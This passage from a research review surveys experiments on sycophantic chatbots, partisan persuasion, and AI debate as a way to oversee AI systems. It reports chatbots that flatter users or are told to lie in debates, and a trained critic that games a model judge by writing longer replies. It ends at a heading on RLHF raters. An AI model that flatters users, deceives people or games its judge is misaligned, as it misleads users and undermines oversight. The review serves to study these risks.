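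The agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme (further from the middle of the scale) and more certain. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports increases of 2.68 points in extremity and 4.04 in certainty. These changes are small, perhaps because people who already hold a firm view have little room to move further. The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

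The evidence on the disagreeing chatbot is less clear. The preprint's abstract reports that the chatbot reduced extremity and certainty, and Iyer reports a 2.28-point fall in extremity. But according to Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines*, the chatbot lowered neither compared with the chat about pets. Futurism quotes a differently worded conclusion from the researchers, so it may have used another version of the preprint.

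People who talked to the agreeing chatbot also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence, kindness and empathy. The chatbot may have complimented them too, so this doesn't show that agreement alone improves people's opinion of themselves.

Participants enjoyed the agreeing chatbot more and chose it over the disagreeing one. They also considered it unbiased and the disagreeing one highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. By contrast, participants in the experiments on personal disputes in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* called the affirming and disapproving chatbots objective about equally often. People may therefore be more suspicious of a chatbot that disagrees with them about politics.

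These participants seem more likely to have been fooled by a biased adviser than to have condoned one. But someone who thinks gun control saves lives will naturally regard a chatbot that supports it as accurate, and the experiment has no agreed answer to check her judgement against. The baseline problem described earlier also applies here, since participants may have preferred the agreeing chatbot because they disliked being challenged. The chat about pets is a good baseline for changes in political attitudes but a poor one for enjoyment, because some people would rather talk about dogs than abortion.

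### One-sided facts and validation

An agreeing chatbot usually tells the user that her view is reasonable and supplies facts that support it. In their third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, Rathje and colleagues varied the facts separately. Participants talked to a chatbot that either agreed or disagreed with them, with or without providing facts. In the bus example, the agreeing chatbot with facts would cite the fuel bills, while the one without facts would only say that the resident's support for electric buses made sense.

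When the chatbots provided facts, the agreeing one left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeing one did. Without facts, there was no difference. People's enjoyment depended mainly on validation. If the facts did most to change attitudes, removing the validation would make the chatbot less enjoyable but leave much of its influence on opinion intact.

Establishing this requires an interaction test, which checks whether the difference with facts is significantly different from the difference without them. It is not quite enough for only the difference with facts to be significant. A chatbot can also mislead with true facts by listing only those that support the user's side.

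A chatbot can influence people more even when they rate it lower. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked with a chatbot before an online discussion with other people. They trusted an opposing chatbot less than the other versions and thought it communicated less well, but their opinions shifted more. This is partly because a chatbot that agrees gives people little reason to change their position. People who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot expressed more agreement with others in the discussion, so they may have picked up its style.

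### Why a sycophantic chatbot can bring decisions closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether agreement pushes people's decisions further in the direction they already favour. Each of 1,510 Americans completed ten of 30 tasks, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and judging a policy that would raise incomes and prices. In most tasks, the decision affected somebody's pay.

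Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided without a conversation or talked for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. The ordinary chatbot had instructions that imitated the style of products such as ChatGPT. The other had the same instructions, plus one to help people feel confident in their initial leaning. Every participant experienced all three conditions on different tasks.

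To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 considerations, each favouring one direction in one task. For example, in a task where people chose how much work to do, the good hourly wage favoured doing more and the boredom favoured doing less. Claude Sonnet 4 marked which considerations the chatbot had raised in each transcript. It also rated how agreeable and how flattering the chatbot was, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants.

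Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by this measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. The figure was 77% for the more sycophantic version.

Conlon and Schwardmann define polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who leaned up and people who leaned down. Without a conversation, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.113 and raised those of people leaning down by 0.103, so the gap shrank by 0.216, or about a fifth. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though significantly in only ten. With the more sycophantic chatbot, it shrank by only 0.033, which was not significant. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

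The likely explanation is that people have usually thought of the arguments for their own side already. Suppose a resident who favours electric buses has thought of 80% of the arguments for them but only 20% of those against. If a chatbot gives her six arguments for and four against, about 1.2 of the supporting ones will be new to her (6 × 0.2), compared with 3.2 of the opposing ones (4 × 0.8), so she learns more from the arguments against her view. If it gives her eight for and two against, about 1.6 on each side will be new, and her opinion should stay roughly where it was. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in the experiment.

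Other evidence supports this explanation. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller in tasks with a right answer. The balance of arguments also predicted changes in the gap better than the chatbot's agreeableness did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that facts affect people's beliefs more than validation does.

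Conlon and Schwardmann also considered whether transparent flattery had backfired and made people doubt themselves. If so, the more sycophantic chatbot should have narrowed the gap more, but it did the opposite. Part of the effect may be an artefact of three tasks that offered only two options, where people couldn't move further in the direction they already favoured. When the researchers replaced those choices with people's certainty about them, the gap still narrowed significantly, by 0.134 instead of about 0.21.

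The more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did. It also seemed to help them less with accuracy, although this difference was not significant in every analysis.

In both sets of experiments, chatbots without special instructions did not make people's positions more extreme. Chatbots told to be sycophantic made political attitudes more extreme, but decisions ended up roughly where they would have been without a conversation. People may feel more loyalty to their views on abortion than to a first guess about an investment, and so be less willing to accept arguments against them. The instructions also differed, and "validate this person's perspective" may produce a more one-sided conversation than "help this person feel confident". Testing both instructions on both kinds of question would show which difference matters.

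### Whether people want still more agreement

After each conversation, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been. They also chose whether to talk to the same chatbot or a different one later, and the choice took effect for a randomly selected 1% of participants.

People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also less inclined to choose it again, though this result was borderline. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreement, but their experiments compared a chatbot that agreed with people to one that challenged them. This experiment compared a very agreeable chatbot to a moderately agreeable one, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. People may like some agreement but dislike too much. An experiment with only two levels of agreement can't detect this, because its result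 depends on which two the researcher picks.

### Varying the tone and the information separately

Instructing a chatbot to be sycophantic changes several things at once. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (fawning) and excitement. People rated a highly sycophantic chatbot much higher than one designed to be low in sycophancy for uncritical agreement (*d* = 2.17) and obsequiousness (*d* = 1.85), and somewhat higher for excitement (*d* = 0.46). If people preferred one of these chatbots, a researcher could not tell whether they were responding to the agreement or the fawning.

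The large differences also show that people can recognise sycophancy when asked about it in a questionnaire. This is compatible with the finding that an agreeing chatbot seems unbiased, because a resident may notice that the chatbot agrees with everything she says and conclude that they are both right.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment that varied tone and information separately. An AI search tool gave participants information about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. The information was biased either for or against the system, and the tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic. The biased information had a strong effect on attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller but significant separate effect. Because the direction of the bias was assigned at random, participants could receive flattery along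 with a message they disagreed with. This makes the experiment closer to a test of personal praise than the others.

The meaning of an independent effect of tone depends on how the researchers score attitudes. If they score support for ranked-choice voting, the effect means that flattery made people warmer or cooler towards the system whatever they read about it. If they score how far attitudes move towards the information, it means that flattery made people more likely to accept what the tool told them. On the support measure, this greater acceptance would appear only as an interaction between tone and information, because flattery would raise support when the information was favourable and lower it when the information was unfavourable, and these changes would cancel out in the average.

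Participants who had come across ranked-choice voting before were less affected by both the bias and the sycophancy, so the results may not apply to issues that most people have already heard a lot about, such as gun control. People who believed that machines are generally objective were more susceptible to the biased information and people who trusted AI were less susceptible, though both of these findings are only correlations.

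### Warning people that the chatbot is on the other side

A chatbot can be less persuasive when people believe it is politically biased, even if its instructions stay the same. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT used truthful arguments to try to persuade them of the view most economists hold.

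Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning also discussed the possible politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed him with a politician from that party. Another group read about bias in general, with no mention of a party, and a control group read nothing.

| Information before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0 to 4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
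|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Biased against the participant's party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with Altman's politics and photograph | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95% confidence interval for the stronger warning runs from 16% to 40%. Both partisan warnings also reduced persuasion compared with the general one, so the party mattered, not just the mention of bias. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* found that telling people an AI had written a message did not significantly change how persuasive it was. People seem to respond more to an AI's political side than to the fact that a message came from an AI.

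People who saw the stronger version of the warning wrote more and argued more, rather than dismissing the chatbot or losing interest. They also rated the chatbot as less persuasive (*d* = −0.31) and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (*d* = −0.20). Even so, the chatbot kept most of its persuasive effect when people were warned that it belonged to the other side.

No participants read that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so the experiment measures how much people penalise an opponent, not how much they reward an ally. A warning about training data is also an accusation of unfairness, while a party label is not necessarily one.

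### Party labels and unexpected opinions

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* varied the chatbot's party and opinion in a two-by-two design with 1,983 Americans. The table shows the effect on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. All figures are differences from a chatbot that shared both the participant's party and opinion.

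| Chatbot's party | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own | 0 | −3.1 |
| Opposing | −5.3 | −3.0 |

Changing the chatbot's label to the opposing party reduced polarization by 5.3 points when the chatbot agreed with the participant, but made almost no difference when it disagreed. Testing only disagreeing chatbots would have suggested that the label didn't matter.

The opponent chatbot that agreed with participants made them feel warmer towards the other party, while the ally chatbot that disagreed made them feel cooler towards their own. Participants also found these surprising conversations less satisfying. Their positions on the issue did not change significantly, and most of the effects had disappeared a month later.

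The chatbot's politeness makes the result for the opponent who disagreed harder to interpret. The researchers had told every chatbot to stay civil, but this might have pleasantly surprised participants who expected hostility from the other party. The 3.0-point reduction also disappeared when the analysis included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

### Appeals to one party and attacks on the other

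*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, comes closest to testing group praise. In its second study, 867 Americans gave their opinion on either free trade or a legal market in kidneys. Some then talked to GPT-4o, which argued in favour, and the rest wrote a paragraph about their own view.

The chatbot told one group why people in their own party would support the proposal, and told another why the opposing party was against it. In the example conversations, the versions differed in more than the party mentioned. The first appealed to the listener's values, sometimes with a compliment, and the second attacked the listener's opponents. In a message for Democrats, the chatbot addressed the reader as "someone who values compassion and the dignity of individual choice". In a message criticising Republicans, it mocked "loud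 politicians who think the world ended in the 1950s".

Both versions changed opinions, the in-group version by 0.33 standard deviations and the out-group version by 0.21, although Sheen had predicted that the out-group version would do better. The difference was not significant (*d* = 0.14, *p* = 0.09).

This is weak evidence that the two approaches are equally effective. With about 286 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from roughly −0.02 to 0.30, and the study had 80% power only for a difference of at least 0.23. The study also didn't include a chatbot that made the same arguments without mentioning a party, so it didn't test whether either version did better than an ordinary argument. One week later, the chatbot groups' opinions had not changed significantly more than those of people who had written a paragraph.

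### What each experiment varied

| Study | Main feature varied | What makes it hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Agreement | Validation may include personal praise |
| *Opinionated Chatbots* | Agreement | An agreeing chatbot has less scope to change opinions |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Agreement | Flattery increased along with it |
| *AI-Supported Information Seeking* | Flattering tone, the closest to personal praise | The effect of tone has two possible meanings |
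| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Group label | The label came with an accusation of bias |
| *Challenging Partisan Expectations* | Group label and agreement, separately | Politeness may be more surprising from an opponent |
| Sheen | Appeal to the listener's group or attack on the other | No version left the groups out |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of group praise. Cavazza and Guidetti's small student election experiment did, but the speaker was a human candidate. The experiments on party labels can't show this effect, because a chatbot can share someone's party without praising it or praise a party without claiming to support it.

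### Controls for in-group flattery

Residents might rate a chatbot more highly when it compliments their town, as in the two-by-two example, for several reasons. They may enjoy the praise, like the friendlier tone, or like any speaker who is generous about other people. Mentioning the town, even without praise, could also make the argument seem more relevant.

Three control chatbots can help rule out these explanations. One would be just as warm without praising any group, perhaps by thanking the resident for her time. Another would mention the town without a compliment. A third would praise a group unrelated to the resident or the buses, such as Norwegian fishermen.

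The experimenter should also show the same praise to people from another town. Suppose a neighbouring town is also considering electric buses, and residents of both towns hear praise for one town or the other. The ratings below are invented.

| Chatbot's compliment | Ratings from the first town | Ratings from the neighbouring town |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the first town | 62 | 56 |
| Praises the neighbouring town | 54 | 60 |

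People in the first town prefer the compliment to their own town by 8 points (62 − 54), and people in the neighbouring town prefer theirs by 4 (60 − 56). The average, 6 points, is the effect of hearing one's own town praised instead of the other. An experiment in the first town alone would have overestimated this effect at 8 points, because the compliment to that town is slightly better written and earns 2 extra points from everyone.

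Even these 6 points might not be a reward for praise. If the towns are rivals, people may be annoyed to hear the other one praised. The ratings for praise of the Norwegian fishermen can show how much of the gap this explains. On average, people give 61 when the chatbot praises their own town and 55 when it praises the other. If they also give 55 when it praises the fishermen, the whole gap comes from pleasure at hearing their own town praised. If they give 58, half of the gap comes from annoyance.

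Assuming the same 25-point standard deviation, 136 people in each of the four cells would give 80% power to detect the 6-point effect. Detecting 3 points of annoyance would take 544 people per cell, including the cells with the fishermen.

In a live conversation, the experimenter should insert the compliment as a fixed sentence at a set point. A chatbot told only to praise the town might also become more agreeable about the buses, which would confound praise with agreement again.

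## How to build opposing sides of equal strength

In most of the experiments so far, each participant heard from one persuader at a time. Researchers can also have two persuaders argue against each other and ask a judge to vote for one of them. The vote is a reward, so a debate between an honest speaker and a liar seems to test directly whether people reward deception.

But the vote also depends on how well each side argues. A *weak-opponent confound* is a false result caused by one side arguing less skilfully than the other, and it can favour either side.

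Suppose two people debate electric buses in front of residents, and one of them lies. The liar has never defended a made-up study before. She names one hospital in her opening speech and a different one when her opponent asks about the study, and she loses. The experimenter concludes that residents see through lies, although a liar who had rehearsed might have won. In another debate, the honest speaker reads out the fuel bills and ignores everything his opponent says about asthma. The liar wins, and the experimenter concludes that residents reward deception, when they may only have rewarded effort.

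Human advisers had a larger truth advantage than AI advisers in the experiments of Jones and colleagues, perhaps partly because the humans lied badly. The researchers suggest that this advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive.

### Testing the best liar available

Irving and Askell discussed this problem in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), when AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language. They considered training AI through debate, where two systems argue over the answer to a question, a person picks the winner, and the systems learn to win. This teaches the systems to be honest only if honesty wins, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments to test whether it does, with people playing both debaters and the judge.

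They argued that such an experiment should test whether the *winning strategy* is honest for a given task and judge. An experimenter who picks debaters at random might find that honesty wins, even though more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. She can train the debaters, let them practise against each other and keep those who win most often, but she can never be sure that no better liar exists.

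This is the right standard for training, because a system rewarded for winning will tend to learn whatever tactics win. A researcher studying how voters respond to ordinary campaigners' lies might reasonably test ordinary liars instead.

Irving and Askell also listed requirements for the task. The experimenters must know the true answer, but the judge must not. The false answer has to be plausible, or the honest debater will win just because the other answer is implausible. The judge also needs some facts to check, so a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw wouldn't work. Neither debater should be able to prove the answer within the time limit, since the opponent's replies would then make no difference.

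Experimenters should also remove *tells*, which are accidental signs of lying such as a change of voice, a lack of eye contact or a pause to make something up. An AI system might have none of these, so if honest debaters won because of tells, the result would not carry over to AI. Judges who read a finished transcript see fewer tells than judges who watch the debate.

Irving and Askell's informal trials show how easily one side can be handicapped. In one game, two debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge could not. One debater lied about the animal, and at the end each could reveal one pixel. The honest player usually won. But the judge could have made the game unfair to the liar by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people can describe a picture faster than they can invent one.

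In a debate between experts about theoretical computer science, a layperson misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater was at a disadvantage because they never found out what needed correcting. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout, then showed the finished transcript to other judges. They also warned that experts may have practised only telling the truth about their subject.

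### What swapping roles can measure

If one debater is better than the other, researchers can correct for this by having them swap roles. Suppose A and B debate many questions. A wins 80% of the time when A is honest and B lies, and 50% of the time when A lies and B is honest. The first result alone would suggest that honesty is a great advantage, and the second alone would suggest that it makes no difference.

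To separate honesty from skill, the experimenter can convert each win rate into *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. An even chance has log-odds of zero. Let *h* be the advantage of being honest and *s* be A's advantage in skill, and assume that the two simply add together:

A honest, B lying: *s* + *h* = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

A lying, B honest: *s* − *h* = ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0

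Both *s* and *h* are therefore 0.69. If the debaters were equally skilled, *s* would be zero and the honest side's odds of winning would be e^0.69, or 2 to 1, so it would win two-thirds of the debates.

The average of the honest side's two win rates, 65%, is almost the same. Averaging works less well when the gap in skill is large. If A's skill multiplied the odds by 20 instead of 2, then when honest, A would win 98% of debates and B would win 9%. The average would be only 53%, even though honesty would improve the odds by the same factor as before.

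With 100 independent debates in each arrangement, the 95% confidence interval for the two-thirds figure runs from about 59% to 73%.

A more serious problem is that some people argue well when honest and badly when they lie. Suppose A and B are equally good honest debaters, and A lies just as well as he tells the truth. When A lies and B is honest, each wins half the time. B lies badly, so A wins 80% of the time when B has to lie. The results are the same as before, but here judges aren't favouring honesty itself. If B practised until she could lie as well as A, the honest side would win half the debates instead of about two-thirds.

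In general, the calculation gives these two people's average skill at honest argument minus their average skill at lying. Swapping roles can't show how much of that difference would disappear with practice, so the experimenter has to train the liars or find better ones.

Two copies of the same AI model can still be unequally matched. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuade better when they argue for the position they favour, so a copy that has to argue against the answer it would otherwise give may be the weaker debater.

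### Debates between AI models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) measured the two skills separately. The debates were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each debater had to defend one of two answers to a question about the plot. In each of three rounds, both wrote their arguments at the same time, with a limit of 150 words per argument. A tool marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story. A model acting as judge saw each debate twice, with the debaters' order reversed the second time.

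The researchers entered 20 versions of four models in a tournament. They gave each version one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones, on the Elo scale used in chess. Elo points are rescaled log-odds, so the 0.69 in the example above would be about 120 points. The models did better when defending right answers, and this advantage grew with their overall skill.

Human judges chose the right answer in 88% of debates, compared with 78% after questioning a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. People who saw only the question and the two answers got 60% right.

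Skill had the opposite effect when there was only one adviser, as selecting for persuasiveness made advisers relatively better at defending wrong answers and led the model judging them to make more mistakes. The findings may therefore be compatible with Jones and colleagues' suggestion that the truth advantage will shrink, since the advisers in that study had no opponents. Greater skill may favour falsehood when nobody replies, but favour the truth when an equally skilful opponent replies and the judge can check the quotations.

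Both kinds of weak opponent may have affected these results. Training had made the models inclined to be honest, so they may have lied badly. But when human judges chose the wrong answer, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotations.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the quotation tool, a debater with the wrong answer could have made up a different story. Like most research on AI debate, their experiment assigned debaters an answer to defend but not the methods to use, so it measures the truth advantage and not whether judges reward lying.

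*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with models as judges. Stronger debaters again made judges more accurate, though only modestly. Debate beat a single adviser on every task, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, it often did about as well answering alone. The researchers note that a single adviser is probably easy to beat because it argues for the wrong answer half the time. A weak opponent can therefore confound comparisons between methods as well as between speakers.

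### Human judges with opinions of their own

People are more likely to have views about COVID-19 than about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested claims about COVID-19 on 68 judges, half with mainstream views of the disease and half with sceptical ones. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o debated whether a claim was true, and in others one copy argued for an assigned answer. Each copy had access to relevant sources, and the judge could ask questions.

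| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Debate, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Single adviser, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Single adviser, mainstream views | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Single adviser, sceptical views | 59.3% | 64.3% |

As in the quiz experiments, the true side had a head start, since 63% of the judges' verdicts favoured it before the debate.

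When a single GPT-4o adviser argued against a judge's first answer with no opponent, it changed the judge's mind in 75% of sessions if that answer was wrong and in 51% if it was correct. Adding an opponent made switches from a right answer to a wrong one less common. Among judges with mainstream views, they happened in 22.9% of all adviser sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, matched the sides more closely. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued at the same time for three rounds, with a limit of 100 words per turn, and the researchers also reversed the order of the arguments. The five experiments had 507 participants, each of whom saw only one debate or adviser.

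The topics were real but obscure developments in science and technology. For each topic, the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people who started with a true general belief and people who started with a false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research into them. This is a good way to get false answers that judges find plausible.

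The researchers also tried to stop the debater with the false answer from conceding. They required every argument to fit a consistent story, such as one in which supersonic airliners never flew. Otherwise, models trained to be truthful might have ended up arguing the same position in different words.

In the main experiment, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single adviser barely changed it (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Some of the 16-point gain may be due to chance, because this group started well below 50%, and people who score that low while partly guessing tend to do better the second time. Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it. They started at about 50% and improved by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. The average gain across the three groups, about 10 points, is probably a better estimate.

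Models were poor substitutes for these judges. Reading the debates made GPT-5.2 more accurate, but made no significant difference to most other models and made Gemma, a small open model, much less accurate.

### Experts against AI

None of these experiments shows how well a person would do against an AI opponent. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B in 100 written Oxford-style debates (formal arguments for and against a motion) with 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who had written what. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth of the 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it higher than people for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for convincingness, evidence and originality.

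That looks like an even match, but with 100 debates the margin of error is nearly 10 percentage points either way if the five raters of each debate mostly agree. The average also combines 20 people of differing skill, so an experimenter who needed an equally strong opponent would have to choose someone ranked near the model.

Raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they had voted for. They may have voted for the side that persuaded them, or become attached to a side after voting for it.

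*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with a much wider range of people. The AI and human persuaders talked separately by text with members of the British public, and each conversation was about one of ten policies. The researchers compared the resulting changes in attitude with those after a chat about something non-political. They instructed the AI to provide plenty of information. Ordinary online workers could win up to £10 for persuading, and the other human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

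| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in attitude, 0 to 100 scale | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 3 hours of conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
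| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had even chosen the issues. None of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average. The AI also beat canvassers in a separate study of charitable donations.

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and see what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect on attitudes rose by only 1 point, which was not significant. The last lead in the table comes from a comparison within the coaching study. By the same calculation, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching.

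Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed did more to close the gap. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI had produced 294 words in less than a second. With the limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 points ahead.

Matching the length took some care because the models did not follow instructions about length exactly. The researchers therefore reset the instruction every day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the data already collected, the new target is

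(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

For example, if the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the data, the target becomes (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. This makes the averages match by the end, although individual messages may still be longer or shorter.

The match was still imperfect. The slowed AI averaged 6.4 exchanges per conversation, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters. Multiplying these by the average message length gives an estimate of about 350 words to each person from the AI and about 280 from the debaters.

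Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's usual lead to the amount of information it provides. Across groups of persuaders and versions of the AI, the number of checkable claims closely predicted the effect on attitudes. But the slowed AI still made about 12 claims per conversation, while the reported increase implies that the coached debaters made between four and five. If only the number of claims mattered, the slowed AI should have beaten them comfortably. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or the limits may have weakened the AI in some other way.

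The human persuaders also had a handicap. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers prevented them from pasting in prepared passages and from typing while they waited for a reply, both of which campaigners can normally do.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

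These studies show how large a weak-opponent confound could be, but they do not test whether people reward deception, because nobody in them had instructions to lie. If a study compared honest human speakers with a lying chatbot, the chatbot might well come out 4 to 8 points ahead even if its lies had no effect. Fact-checking of the conversations does suggest that people seldom notice when claims are inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People's feeling of having learned a lot was also as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

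### Measuring each argument on its own

Experimenters can measure the strength of each argument before pairing it with an opposing one. Political scientists have done this with *frames*, which present one consideration as the most important in an issue. A frame in favour of the electric buses might be children's health, and one against them might be the cost to taxpayers.

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman had a separate group judge how effective individual frames were. They then presented strong and weak frames in various combinations, in experiments about limits on urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. A frame's quality mattered more than how often people encountered it. Competition between frames changed their influence but did not eliminate it.

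Without such a pretest, a researcher who compared a strong frame with a weak one might have mistaken the difference in strength for a preference for one side. The same mistake is easy to make with lies, since residents may care more about asthma than about fuel bills.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can steer a judge's interpretation by how they frame truthful evidence. An experimenter who calls one side honest therefore has to decide whether that side may leave out inconvenient facts, and apply the same rule in every debate.

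### A debate about the buses

To test whether residents reward lying, an experimenter could use the same model on both sides, with the same instructions about effort, the same time to prepare and the same file of real evidence. The only difference would be that one side would also be allowed to invent evidence.

People can make an honest case both for and against electric buses, so the liar should defend each position in half of the debates. Each side should also speak first in half of them. Combining these requirements gives four versions of the debate, shown here with invented results.

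| Side for the buses | Side against the buses | First speaker | Wins for the buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Lying | For | 71% |
| Honest | Lying | Against | 62% |
| Lying | Honest | For | 57% |
| Lying | Honest | Against | 48% |

The honest side wins 71%, 62%, 43% and 52% of debates in the four versions, an average of 57%. Averaged the same way, the side in favour of the buses wins 59.5% of the time, and whoever speaks first wins 54.5%. An experimenter who ran only the first version would have reported that the honest side wins 71% of debates, although most of its lead came from arguing the more popular position and speaking first.

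Detecting a win rate of 57% with 80% power takes about 400 independent votes. Votes from several residents on the same transcript provide less information than the same number of votes on different transcripts, because one unusually good speech could sway everyone who reads it.

Before the debates, separate groups of residents should each read one argument. If they find an honest argument for the buses more convincing than an honest argument against them, the experimenter can choose a proposal with more evenly matched arguments. She should also test the liar alone and read the transcripts for refusals and half-hearted lies. A model that keeps admitting that its evidence is weak lies too poorly to be used in the debates. Some of the models in Costello and colleagues' experiments would have failed this test, since they often argued against the conspiracy theory they were supposed to promote.

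The experimenter should then make both sides more skilful and repeat the debates. A simple way to do this, used by Khan and colleagues, is to have the model write several versions of each argument and use the one that a second model predicts will be most persuasive. Both sides should get the same number of versions. If the honest side wins 57% of debates with one version per argument, 54% with four and 49% with sixteen, it probably led at first because the dishonest side lied badly. If the honest side's share of wins rose with skill instead, that would be much better evidence that honesty is the stronger strategy.

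These steps also matter outside experiments, because some developers show raters arguments for both possible answers. If one argument is much weaker, the rater may learn more about the debaters' skill than about which answer is correct.

### When matching removes the advantage of lying

An experimenter can match the two sides too closely. A liar can invent as much evidence as they need, but they largely lose this advantage if each side may use only four pieces. If the experimenter also discards every invented study that residents find more exciting than the fuel bills, the debate shows only that lies do no better than facts when both are dull.

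In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model. One copy of the model solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker model judged them. Without a word limit, the critic's replies grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but also prevented the critic from explaining some of its points clearly. The judge was a model, so the right limit for human judges could be quite different.

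The best solution is to run one contest that limits the amount of evidence and one that doesn't. Suppose the honest side wins 60% of debates about the buses when each side has four pieces of evidence, but 45% when the liar can invent more without limit. The first result shows how residents respond to invented evidence when both sides have the same amount. The second is closer to what would happen in a real campaign.

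Even then, the 15-point drop could be due to the amount of evidence rather than its falsity. A third contest can separate these explanations by giving the honest side real evidence in the same quantity as the liar's. If the honest side's share returns to 60%, inventing evidence helped mainly because it gave the liar more to say. For some false claims, that much real evidence against them doesn't exist or hasn't been collected yet. The experimenter can then lengthen the honest side's case only by padding it, which would create another weak opponent.

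## Raters whose judgements train AI systems

Many developers train chatbots through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the chatbot learns to write more of the kind they prefer. A rater who prefers an answer because they believe a lie in it may therefore help teach the chatbot to tell that lie to other people.

### From a comparison to a change in behaviour

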